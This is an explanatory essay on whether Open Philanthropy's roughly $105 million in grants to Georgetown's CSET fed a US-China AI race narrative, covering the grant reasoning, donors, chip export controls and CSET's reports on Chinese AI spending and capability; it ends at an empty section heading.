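# Did Open Philanthropy's Funding of Georgetown's CSET Strengthen the US-China AI Competition Narrative?

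## What is CSET, who pays for it, and what is disputed?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, DC, that studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security. It writes mainly for the US government. CSET opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By the end of 2021, the foundation had committed about $100 million. In those years CSET became a leading source in Washington on Chinese AI and AI chips. In October 2022, the US government restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Open Philanthropy funded CSET because it feared that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and arms races were among the dangers that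 concerned it. The dispute is over whether its funding contributed to an arms race.

### The organization

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research organization of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy's public record of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes his founding team, much of which had also worked in US intelligence. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch. Dewey Murdick, the head of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and had studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

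Murdick took over from Matheny in 2021, and Toner succeeded him on September 2, 2025, as CSET announced in *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. CSET had dropped "interim" from her title by the summer, and its profile now lists her as Executive Director.

CSET's staff has stayed at about the same size for five years. It reported more than 50 full-time employees in 2021, and in July 2026 it listed 56 people under *Our Team*, seven of them non-resident fellows or affiliates. That is large for a think tank with one subject. Toner writes in CSET's annual report for 2025 (CSET, 2026) that the center quickly became the world's largest research organization working on AI policy.

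Its method is unusual too. A data team collects large sets of records, such as scientific papers and procurement notices, and turns them into figures for analysts. A translation manager oversees English versions of foreign documents, many of them Chinese. For a September 2025 report, researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military and identified the suppliers, which included both old state contractors and newer commercial firms. Toner told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that the data team has to establish, for example, that "Google London" and "DeepMind" are both Google, or any count by company will be wrong (*Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, 2025). She added that older institutions such as RAND and CSIS now do similar work.

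CSET describes itself as nonpartisan. Under its *Funding Policy*, it does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions, although its authors may assess which actions would promote security. In practice, the line between assessment and advocacy is thin. Toner told ChinaTalk that from the beginning the staff have sought out the relevant policymakers, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation. Toner also said that CSET has no house view and that its researchers may disagree in public on contested questions. So "CSET argued" is usually shorthand for what particular authors argued.

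### The funder and its money

Open Philanthropy shares much of its outlook with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. The foundation picks its causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other donors spend on it, and how much additional money could achieve. Advanced AI ranks high on these criteria if one believes that an accident with a very capable system, or its deliberate misuse, could harm people on an enormous scale. The foundation also argues that competing companies will spend too little on safety, because a company that advances AI collects the rewards at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly borne by others. It repeated this argument in November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

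Many effective altruists agree. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the movement, runs a *Transformative AI Fund* devoted mainly to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Its grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, far less than the foundation's $55 million. Concern about these risks led the foundation to fund security research because it wanted officials to get good advice about AI before they had to act.

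Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, has been its main funder, so both keep records of the grants. The amounts below come from those records, including the Good Ventures entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | five years | launch of CSET |
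| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | – | general support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | three years | general support |
| August 2021 or later | $3,330,000 | three years | study of dual-use research in the biosciences |

Open Philanthropy's three grants motivated by concern about AI add up to $101.92 million. The bioscience grant, from its biosecurity program, brings the total to $105.25 million.

CSET announced its 2021 renewal as an increase of $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant. The August grant and the bioscience grant add up to $42.25 million, so CSET probably counted them together. According to Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, the renewal was to fund CSET through 2025. CSET does not include Open Philanthropy among the donors it thanks for gifts made in 2025, the largest of whom were Craig Falls and Google.org. Open Philanthropy's commitment may have ended without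 renewal, it may have paused its giving, or it may have made the payments in earlier years.

On its funding page CSET sorts its donors into bands by size of gift:

| Band | Donors |
|---|---|
| $10 million and above | Open Philanthropy |
| $1 million to $9,999,999 | the Hewlett, McGovern, Musk and NobleReach foundations; Google.org; Craig Falls |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | The Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation |
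| $200,000 to $499,999 | the Rockefeller, Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations; the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum; the Rob Granieri Fund; Effective Giving |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | Apple, Microsoft, Google Research, Scale AI and Leidos; the National Science Foundation; Schmidt Sciences; the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative; the Chao family; one anonymous entry |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | Domino Data Lab, Forterra, Nvidia, Richard Danzig, Timothy McDonald, one anonymous entry |

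The bands allow a rough estimate of how much CSET has depended on Open Philanthropy. The other donors together gave between about $8 million and about $66 million, depending on where each falls within its band. Open Philanthropy's grants total $105.25 million, so its share is roughly between 61 and 93 percent, assuming that the bands cover all years and that it paid its grants in full. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range, since it would be at the bottom only if six donors had each given just under $10 million. Hewlett's two recorded grants, for instance, total under $2.3 million.

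The terms of the grants matter as well as their size. In 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million for a program on AI and cybersecurity, and in 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation gave $250,000 for work on how the federal government might use generative AI. Open Philanthropy's two 2021 grants for AI work, by contrast, were for general support, which let CSET choose its own topics. Murdick told The Hoya that the money gave his staff "more freedom to explore". CSET says it sets its agenda based on policymakers' questions and its researchers' judgment. A funder with no say over individual reports can still influence research by deciding whether an institution exists, how big it is, and whom to trust to lead it.

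### Chips, machines and export controls

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon that can carry billions of electronic switches. Advanced chips have more and smaller switches, so they do more calculations with the same electricity. The chips that matter most for AI, many of them Nvidia's, run huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, as training a large AI model requires. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centers, and the resulting processing power is called compute.

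Making the chips takes hundreds of steps, in which machines lay down thin films of material, print circuit patterns on them with light, and etch the patterns in. A few firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Because there are so few suppliers, their governments can cut other countries off, which makes this stage of production a chokepoint.

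They do so with export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers or require the seller to get a license first. The US foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. For example, a factory in Asia that uses American machines may need permission from the US government before it ships a chip to China.

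Cutting off chip imports leaves a country short of compute fairly soon, while cutting off chipmaking machines makes it harder for the country to produce its own chips for years. Saif Khan, who wrote about semiconductors at CSET before he went into government, now runs a think tank that has projected the effect of controls on the machines. As he explains in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, it projects that immediately stopping exports of the machines could leave China making roughly 100 times fewer AI chips than the United States by the mid-2030s. The forecast comes from people who favor the policy, but it does show why specialists argue so hard over these machines.

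### Competition and race

People often conflate two accounts of US-China relations in AI, which makes the dispute over CSET hard to follow.

In the competition narrative, the United States and China are rivals for leadership in AI, and falling behind is a main danger. A typical sentence would be "China is catching up in AI, and the United States should act to keep its lead." Much of CSET's own language fits this narrative. In 2025 it held a symposium titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, and in its annual report it warns that China's varied approach to advanced AI could threaten American leadership.

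The race narrative adds the claim that whoever reaches a finish line first wins a lasting advantage, perhaps even a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The finish line is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A typical sentence would be "Whoever builds AGI first will dominate the century, so America must get there before China."

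The difference matters because it changes how risky caution is. A competitor that slows down to test its systems loses some ground but may make it up later. If the race has a permanent prize, the same delay could mean losing for good, and people who worry about AI safety expect developers to cut corners in that situation.

In practice, a speaker's wording is a poor guide to which account they hold. Before the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said in a WYSO radio interview, *Defining global leadership in AI at Trump-Xi summit* (2026), that the two countries were "locked in a race for AI supremacy". She did not say what would happen at the end of the race, and in the same answer she proposed hotlines between the two governments for AI incidents. Although she used the vocabulary of the race narrative, her advice does not depend on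 it. CSET is hard to place for a similar reason. Toner told ChinaTalk that most of her colleagues are not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon, yet one of CSET's teams has published several reports on China's pursuit of AGI.

### Four claims, each of which can fail

Critics of the grant say Open Philanthropy paid for research that made AI more dangerous. Their argument is a chain of four claims, and each needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the supposed cause. Comparing before and after is not enough, because Washington's interest in Chinese technology was growing for many reasons.

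1. The money shaped the research. This fails if the same people would have written much the same papers elsewhere, with other funding. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, thinks that CSET exists only because of Matheny, whom funders trusted when hardly any of them cared about China and AI. If he is right, the money mattered a great deal in 2019, but so did one man's reputation, and Matheny might have raised money somewhere else.

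2. The research shaped policy. CSET could point by 2021 to citations in reports by the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and to former staff at the National Security Council. A citation proves that somebody read the work. It does not prove that a decision would have gone differently without it, since officials also cite research that supports what they already mean to do.

3. The research or the policy strengthened the competition narrative, or turned it into a race narrative. The counterfactual here is what politicians, companies and journalists would have said about China anyway. Cause and effect may also run backwards, if the rivalry created the demand for CSET's reports.

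4. The result made AI more dangerous. Even a stronger narrative might have had mixed effects. It could push American companies to hurry, and it could also persuade a government to take powerful AI seriously enough to regulate it. Chip controls might provoke China or slow it down. The comparison is with the danger that the world would have faced without them.

Because the third claim contains an "or", the charge could hold even if the claim about policy is false. Research can feed a narrative directly, through newspapers and congressional hearings, even if it never changes a rule. Still, several uncertain steps together leave a good deal of doubt. If, for illustration, each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the whole chain has a 24 percent chance, and the three-step version without the policy claim has a 34 percent chance.

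Defenders of the grant rely on much the same causal claims as its critics. Anyone who says Open Philanthropy's money made AI policy wiser must also accept that the money shaped CSET's research and that the research shaped policy. If the government would have done the same things without CSET, the grant deserves little blame or credit for those policies.

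## Why did a funder that feared an AI arms race pay for security research?

Open Philanthropy paid for CSET because it thought American security officials cared too much about having the best technology and too little about losing control of it. It expected these officials to make large decisions about AI whether or not they understood it, and it wanted people they trusted to advise them first. The foundation therefore meant CSET, at least in part, to counter arms-race thinking about AI. It is less clear that the way it set up CSET was likely to do so.

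### The argument for the grant

Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant for the foundation, announced it on February 28, 2019. His post, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), mostly refers readers to the grant page, so that page is the main public record of the foundation's reasoning. CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it is unlikely to express doubts about them bluntly.

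On that page Open Philanthropy first argued that if AI research continued to move quickly, people would demand government action more often. Governments might respond with large funding decisions or regulation, and either could do a great deal of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. So the foundation funded good information and advice in general, without committing to any particular policy.

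It then wrote that security and foreign policy officials are "often overly focused on technological superiority". It ranked accidents and "emergent effects", such as arms-race dynamics, among the most important risks from advanced AI. It argued that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse, but that officials could reduce them if they took them seriously.

The general argument would justify funding any competent think tank, while the specific one justifies funding only a think tank that changes what officials worry about. An accurate report on Chinese chip factories, for example, serves the first purpose but does nothing for the second and may work against it.

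The goals the foundation listed for CSET fit the general argument better. CSET was to assess technological developments, particularly in countries that interested US policymakers, to write briefings with practical policy options, and to prepare people for government jobs. Accidents and arms races do not appear among the goals. China comes up only in the founders' biographies, and export controls do not come up at all. The foundation was relying on the founders to bring the concern about safety.

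Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet under its "hits-based" approach, in which it accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

### Technology Roulette

The view that officials overrate superiority came from *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. He wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

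Danzig accepted that the American military has strong reasons to seek superior technology, mainly deterrence. But deterrence discourages deliberate attacks, not accidents. Rivals also tend to acquire new technology soon after its inventors do. More armed forces then operate complex systems that interact in ways nobody has tested, and some of those forces have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets than the United States. So the more successfully America pursues superiority, the greater the risk that somebody loses control. Danzig thought no one could estimate this risk reliably.

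He had little confidence in the usual safeguard of having a human approve the machine's decisions. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) explains that commanders see a modern battle mostly through screens. If the same machines supply all the information on those screens, the human is no longer an independent check.

Danzig uses "emergent effect" to mean a property of a whole system that none of its parts has. His example is the outbreak of the First World War. Railroads, telegraphs and mobilization plans let governments deploy huge armies fast, and together they put each government under pressure to move before its rivals did. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The AI arms race that the foundation feared has the same form, because it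 could end in disaster even if every participant acted sensibly.

Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents and to design systems that recover well from failure. His most demanding recommendation was that the United States work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans, norms and treaties.

Open Philanthropy had helped fund this report. In August 2017 it gave CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Helen Toner, later one of CSET's founders, investigated that grant. A second grant of $400,352 followed in September 2018. So when the foundation cited Danzig in support of CSET, it was citing an argument it had already paid to spread. The foundation had not commissioned the argument, which Danzig had drafted before the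 first grant. It gave "broad alignment" with his concerns as its main reason for the funding.

His advice to work with opponents attracted much less money. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to prevent miscalculation over military AI. The first CSET grant was more than 500 times as large. The ratio is a poor measure of the foundation's priorities because a working group costs far less than a think tank, but the large institution it built advised only one side.

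### Four reservations and a missing one

The first of the foundation's four stated reservations about the grant was that it might be too early to give useful advice, because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. This was a fair worry, but the foundation did not discuss how that uncertainty could affect the choice of research topics. Researchers who cannot say much about future AI systems will tend to study what they can count today, such as engineers, papers and factories, and countries use the same counts to compare themselves with their rivals.

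The foundation also worried that CSET might cause premature regulation by drawing attention to the connection between security and AI, but it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Muehlhauser's own position had moved a long way by April 2023, when his *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* called for "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" and proposed licenses for developing the most advanced models.

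The foundation also noted how much depended on Matheny, and it closed with the general point that new organizations meet problems nobody anticipates.

Open Philanthropy did not list the possibility that CSET might feed rivalry with China. But if attention to AI as a security matter could make officials regulate too early, as the foundation worried, it could also make them compete harder. If officials were as preoccupied with superiority as the foundation believed, they would seem more likely to compete than to regulate.

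Some of the people involved had thought of this. The foundation named arms races in its case for the grant. Matheny had dealt with a version of the problem at IARPA, where he used a checklist of questions before launching a research program. One question, as Breaking Defense reproduces it, was how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the program and how to reduce that risk. The same question could also have been asked about CSET, a Washington think tank run by a former intelligence official and staffed with experts on Chinese technology. The foundation may have asked it privately, or it may have been so sure that CSET would counter race thinking that it did not consider whether CSET might cause it.

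The omission does support a narrower criticism, that Open Philanthropy did not tell the public how it would notice if CSET was making the rivalry worse, or what it would do in that case.

### What the founders believed

Some of the founders had a record of criticizing the race narrative. In November 2018, two months before the grant, Toner and two co-authors published an essay in Foreign Affairs about the book *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had led Google China. Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. He argued that the great discoveries were over and that success now depended on entrepreneurs and data, both of which China had plenty of.

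In *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018), Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding disagreed with both premises. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations, and these were continuing, so America's strength in basic research still mattered. And data mostly help with the questions they relate to. Chinese companies might be very good at predicting which news stories Chinese readers would like, but it was far from clear that this would affect the military balance. The three were also skeptical of China's state plans. Its $150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on semiconductors in 2017 alone.

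They warned that exaggerating China's advantages would make an already zero-sum debate worse, and that a Cold War mindset could lead countries to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. But they did not reject competition, and recommended funding basic research and acting against illicit technology transfer. They wanted any tougher policy to rest on "solid intelligence".

Their remedy for race thinking was better information about China, which much of CSET's work would supply. But such information calms the debate only when it shows that China is weaker than people fear. It can strengthen race thinking when research finds that China is strong, or when readers remember only the alarming parts of a balanced report.

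Toner took the same position after CSET opened. She told a congressional commission in 2019 that it would make mistakes if it treated AI as a "widget" to lock inside America's borders, because researchers publish most of their advances openly. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019), she said she sometimes tests a sentence about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics", and explained why she thought talk of an arms race was premature. The next month she discussed the problems of the arms race narrative with Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, on the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative* (2019). Toner's point about widgets concerns algorithms, so someone could accept it and still think it possible to contain chips, which are physical goods from a small number of factories.

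Open Philanthropy described eight members of the founding team on its grant page, and five of them had held government posts in intelligence, defense or national security. Only two had an evident connection with effective altruism or its way of thinking. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then been affiliated with an Oxford center for AI governance. Matheny had worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, and the foundation believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost.

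People with government experience could also understand the risk of arms races. Michael Sulmeyer, for example, had worked at the Pentagon on arms control and on strategic stability with Russia and China. Ben Buchanan, an academic, had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), about how a state's defensive measures in cyberspace can look threatening to others. But William Hannas had spent years at the CIA doing an intelligence analyst's ordinary job, finding out what rivals have. This mix gave CSET the credibility in Washington that the foundation wanted, but it also made concern about AI catastrophe one outlook among several.

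### Matheny leaves

The foundation came close to making Matheny's leadership a condition of the grant. His leadership contributed substantially to its case for funding CSET, and it wrote that if he left, it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET and its alignment with CSET's plans.

He left two years later. Good Ventures still listed him as CSET's leader when the foundation recommended another $8 million in January 2021. CSET announced his move to the White House on March 8, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He took three posts at once across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. FedScoop reported that Dewey Murdick had replaced him as interim director.

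In August, five months after the announcement, the foundation recommended the $38.9 million renewal. In its two-paragraph published account, it said only that the money would add to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI, and did not mention Matheny or his departure.

The foundation may have reconsidered, as it had promised, and been satisfied. Murdick and Toner were both founders, and CSET had more than two years of work to show. CSET called the renewal a "vote of confidence" in its research and policy outcomes, but CSET was the recipient. The public record does not show whether the foundation reviewed its support carefully, or at all.

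The first grant covered five years, so on paper Matheny's departure did not force any decision about money until about 2024. The foundation chose to expand early, and its two awards for AI work in 2021 raised its commitment by 85 percent. By then it could read what CSET had written about China and chips, whereas in 2019 it had backed a plan and a person. Anyone who thinks those publications fed the rivalry therefore has a stronger complaint about the 2021 awards than about the original grant.

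### How much could the funder steer?

Open Philanthropy had the most influence over CSET when deciding whether to fund it. In 2019 it could have declined to back Matheny, or asked for a research program on accidents and cooperation with China. In 2021 it could have let the original grant run out. Between those decisions it had few formal ways to influence CSET's work, because CSET's staff chose their own topics and, according to CSET, did not have to meet short-term deliverables.

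These arrangements protect CSET from its donors better than they protect the foundation's original purpose. Open Philanthropy believed that security officials asked the wrong questions, then funded an organization that takes many of its questions from them. For example, Toner testified before a commission that Congress created to look for risks in America's dealings with China. She recalled that the questions it sent her closely matched topics on which CSET already had draft reports. A researcher can answer such questions calmly and accurately, as she apparently did, and still spend most of her time on China as a threat.

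Critics suspect more direct influence. The Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) that after joining the White House, Matheny brought in Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that such arrangements let AI fellows shape policy for the benefit of their organizations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

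The Examiner conceded that these ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. That explanation is more plausible here, and it also fits the Danzig grants. The Examiner also noted that Moskovitz, one of the foundation's two main donors, was a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic. That round took place in early 2021, so it cannot explain the 2019 grant. It came before the August renewal, so it is fair to ask whether the investment affected that decision, but the Examiner offered no evidence that it did.

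### What the foundation's grantmaker said later

Open Philanthropy appears never to have published an assessment of CSET's results. The closest substitutes are two posts by Muehlhauser, and the second gives only his personal views.

Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) opens with a success story from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Its experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and helped draft the law that followed. By 2013, the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case only to show how much technology governance can achieve. As critics say happened with CSET, foundations paid for research that became policy, but the Cold War policy reduced danger by helping a former enemy.

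In the same post, Muehlhauser admitted that for many AI policy goals, the foundation did not know whether achieving them would be good or bad in the long run. He called this "sign uncertainty" and illustrated it with a hypothetical $1 million grant that had a 60 percent chance of no effect and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, for an expected value of 40 units. If half of that 40 percent chance were instead a chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value would fall to zero, even though the grant would be just as likely to have a large effect. Evidence that CSET was highly influential is therefore not enough to show that it was a good investment.

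Muehlhauser described the CSET grants as a way to give governments better advice on issues such as "great power technology competition", and did not mention correcting a fixation on superiority. But the work he considered helpful included a 2019 Foreign Affairs article in which Paul Scharre argued that the real risk for each country was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. It also included a 2020 analysis of semiconductor supply chains by CSET's Saif Khan. Muehlhauser thought that work of this kind had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, but only slightly in each case, and usually with some doubt about whether it had helped or hurt.

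By the time of Muehlhauser's second post, in April 2023, the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips, and he also had an unpaid seat on Anthropic's board. He left the chip controls out of his twelve recommendations and discussed them in a footnote, saying they had "both pros and cons". He saw one possible benefit in the controls on chipmaking equipment, because they help preserve a single worldwide supply chain to which governments could later attach safety measures.

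He was less supportive of other policies meant to strengthen the United States, such as subsidies for chip factories and funding for AI research. He had weakly favored them a year earlier, but now weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably make advanced AI arrive sooner. He did not say what the drawbacks of the chip controls were, or whether they included a more hostile China.

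## What did CSET report about China's AI strength and talent?

CSET's researchers gave Washington a mixed picture of China. They estimated that Beijing spent far less on AI research than many Americans believed, and in 2023 Toner and two co-authors judged Chinese language models to be years behind. But they also estimated that the Chinese military spent about as much on AI as the American military, and that Chinese universities would soon award nearly twice as many science doctorates as American universities. In most of this work, they assumed that the two countries were competing, but they seldom described the competition as a race with a definite end.

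Critics of CSET often treat three questions as one: how strong its authors think China is, what they want Washington to do, and whether they believe in a race. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. Someone may call for more visas because they think China is strong, or for cutting off its chips because they think it is weak and want to keep it that way.

### Spending on research

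In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method, and she did not say that the money came from the government or was for research. Commentators often assumed both. An article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

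Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, tried to work out how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development in 2018. China does not publish this figure, so they started with the Finance Ministry's accounts, which show $63.3 billion of spending on civilian research and development, and estimated how much of it went to AI.

For basic research, CSET used grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation as a sample. A keyword search found 1,268 AI-related grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money. Using the foundation's own categories, CSET put the share between 1.2 and 3.2 percent. For applied research and development, CSET read 40 government calls for proposals describing 594 projects. Only 22 projects passed a strict test that required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, while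 85 passed a looser test that also counted robotics and "smart" infrastructure. After adjusting for the size of each program, CSET put the AI share at 3 to 10 percent.

The military part of the estimate required more guesswork. The ministry's accounts leave $44.8 billion of science spending unexplained. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60 percent went to research and that up to a tenth of that research concerned AI, which gave at most $2.7 billion for military AI research.

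They estimated total spending at between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. They had very little confidence in the exact figures and asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude. They were much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year, because an estimate that high would require far more extreme assumptions. The United States planned to spend a similar amount in 2020, about $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion on military AI research, but they had not studied American spending in depth.

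CSET also looked at guidance funds, state-backed venture capital funds often cited in claims about Chinese spending. It found 48 that might invest in AI, with a combined target of $628 billion. But China's guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they had announced, they spend their money over several years, and most of it goes to other industries. Under generous assumptions, between $2 billion and $8 billion reached AI businesses in 2018, and little of that would have paid for research.

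MIT Technology Review wrote that the numbers "directly oppose the prevailing narrative". Acharya and Arnold gave no policy advice. Their lower figures did not immediately replace the higher ones, even at CSET. A month later, three of their colleagues mentioned estimates of "tens of billions of dollars" for the guidance funds and said the funds deserved more analysis.

The estimate also covers only 2018. The security company Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that by early 2025 Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded American federal and state funding, although private investment was far larger in the United States. So the 2019 memo is good evidence that Americans were exaggerating China's spending at the time, but it doesn't show how much China spends today.

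### What the Chinese military buys

The CSET report that critics could most easily call alarming is *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), which examines purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It draws on more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. It identifies 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, 1.9 percent of the public contracts awarded between April and November.

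Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated from these contracts that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. This was a minimum, and they judged the total roughly equal to what the American military spends on AI. The PLA was buying AI mainly to analyze intelligence, predict when equipment would need repair, wage information warfare, and help autonomous vehicles navigate and recognize targets. Most of its suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, many of which had received some state support.

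These findings are closer to the 2019 memo than their tone suggests. In the memo, Acharya and Arnold put Chinese military research on AI at up to $2.7 billion, and *Harnessed Lightning* put purchases at $1.6 billion or more. Although they measure different things, both estimates are in the low billions. The memo's estimate seemed reassuring because it was compared with a claim of $70 billion, while *Harnessed Lightning* compared its own with the Pentagon's budget, which made it seem worrying.

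Fedasiuk and colleagues found that only 8 percent of the 273 suppliers they identified appeared on American sanctions or export control lists. Some suppliers made a business of buying foreign components and reselling them to sanctioned defense companies. The researchers warned that the PLA might use such suppliers to obtain technology from the United States and its partners, including advanced chips, and they thought that limits on chips might hold back Chinese military AI. Their evidence on China's strength therefore pointed toward a policy of denying China access to this technology. They were more cautious about the effects of Chinese spending, writing that it "remains to be seen" how AI might change the military balance in the region.

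Later accounts of the report left out some of that caution. The South China Morning Post reported that all but 22 of the 273 suppliers were under American restrictions, when only about 22 were. It also wrote that China might be spending as much as the United States or more. CSET repeated the "more" on its own website, although the report's summary had called the two countries' spending roughly equal.

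CSET has also published less alarming work on the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defense experts described technical problems that could keep the PLA from using AI well. In his introduction, he cites a 2017 speech in which Xi Jinping told the PLA to adopt AI faster. In the same speech, Xi set 2020 as the target date for basic mechanization, an earlier stage of modernization that the PLA had not yet completed.

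### Who is ahead?

*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020) compared the United States and China on twelve points, including chips, data, universities, diplomacy and military power. It concluded that neither country had a clear advantage and that it was too early to name a long-term leader.

The comparison between the two countries depends on the measure. A Tsinghua University study counted 28,536 AI specialists in the United States and 18,232 in China. Among top researchers, judged by how often others cite their work, the American lead was proportionally larger, at 5,518 to 977. China led in patent applications, but Imbrie and colleagues warned that state incentives can distort such figures. They saw no general advantage for either country in data, and they did not expect new algorithms to give either a lasting lead, since researchers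 shared so much of their work openly.

CSET researchers advised the United States to raise total research spending to at least 3 percent of GDP, fund long-term AI research with a focus on safety and testing, and welcome foreign students and engineers. They accepted export controls on chips as an option but warned against overusing them.

The brief is skeptical of the idea of an AI race. It says progress in AI is likely to look "less like the space race" because it depends on decades of refinement by many people. It also warns that arms racing could lead both countries to deploy AI systems without adequate safeguards, and that these systems could fail unpredictably when they interact at machine speed. This is very close to Danzig's argument, which Open Philanthropy had relied on, but it takes up only a few sentences of the brief, which is about how the United States can keep its advantages.

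Three years later, the debate had shifted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China catch up. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article in Foreign Affairs, that this fear was overblown.

Chinese researchers had told Toner and her co-authors that China's models were at least two or three years behind. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system from 2021, had impressed Western journalists because it had ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine a model's output) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But it combined several models, which inflated the count. Toner and her co-authors also identified 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese chips.

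Censorship also hampered Chinese developers. One Chinese executive joked that his country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules would also have required developers to verify that their training data was true, which is nearly impossible for text collected from the internet.

The three authors wanted Congress to regulate AI, and they compared fear of China to the "missile gap", the imaginary Soviet lead that shaped American policy during the Cold War. In this case, a lower estimate of China's AI strength directly supported a safety policy, as CSET's founders had hoped good information would.

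The weakness of this approach is that it makes the case for regulation depend partly on China being behind. Toner and her co-authors granted that regulation would harm American interests if it crippled American companies while Chinese ones flourished. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that in DeepSeek's own tests performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Toner and her co-authors had acknowledged that China's position might improve, and their points about censorship and the harms of unregulated AI do not depend on the size of the gap. But after R1, readers had less reason to be reassured by a gap of two or three years.

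### Other routes to general AI

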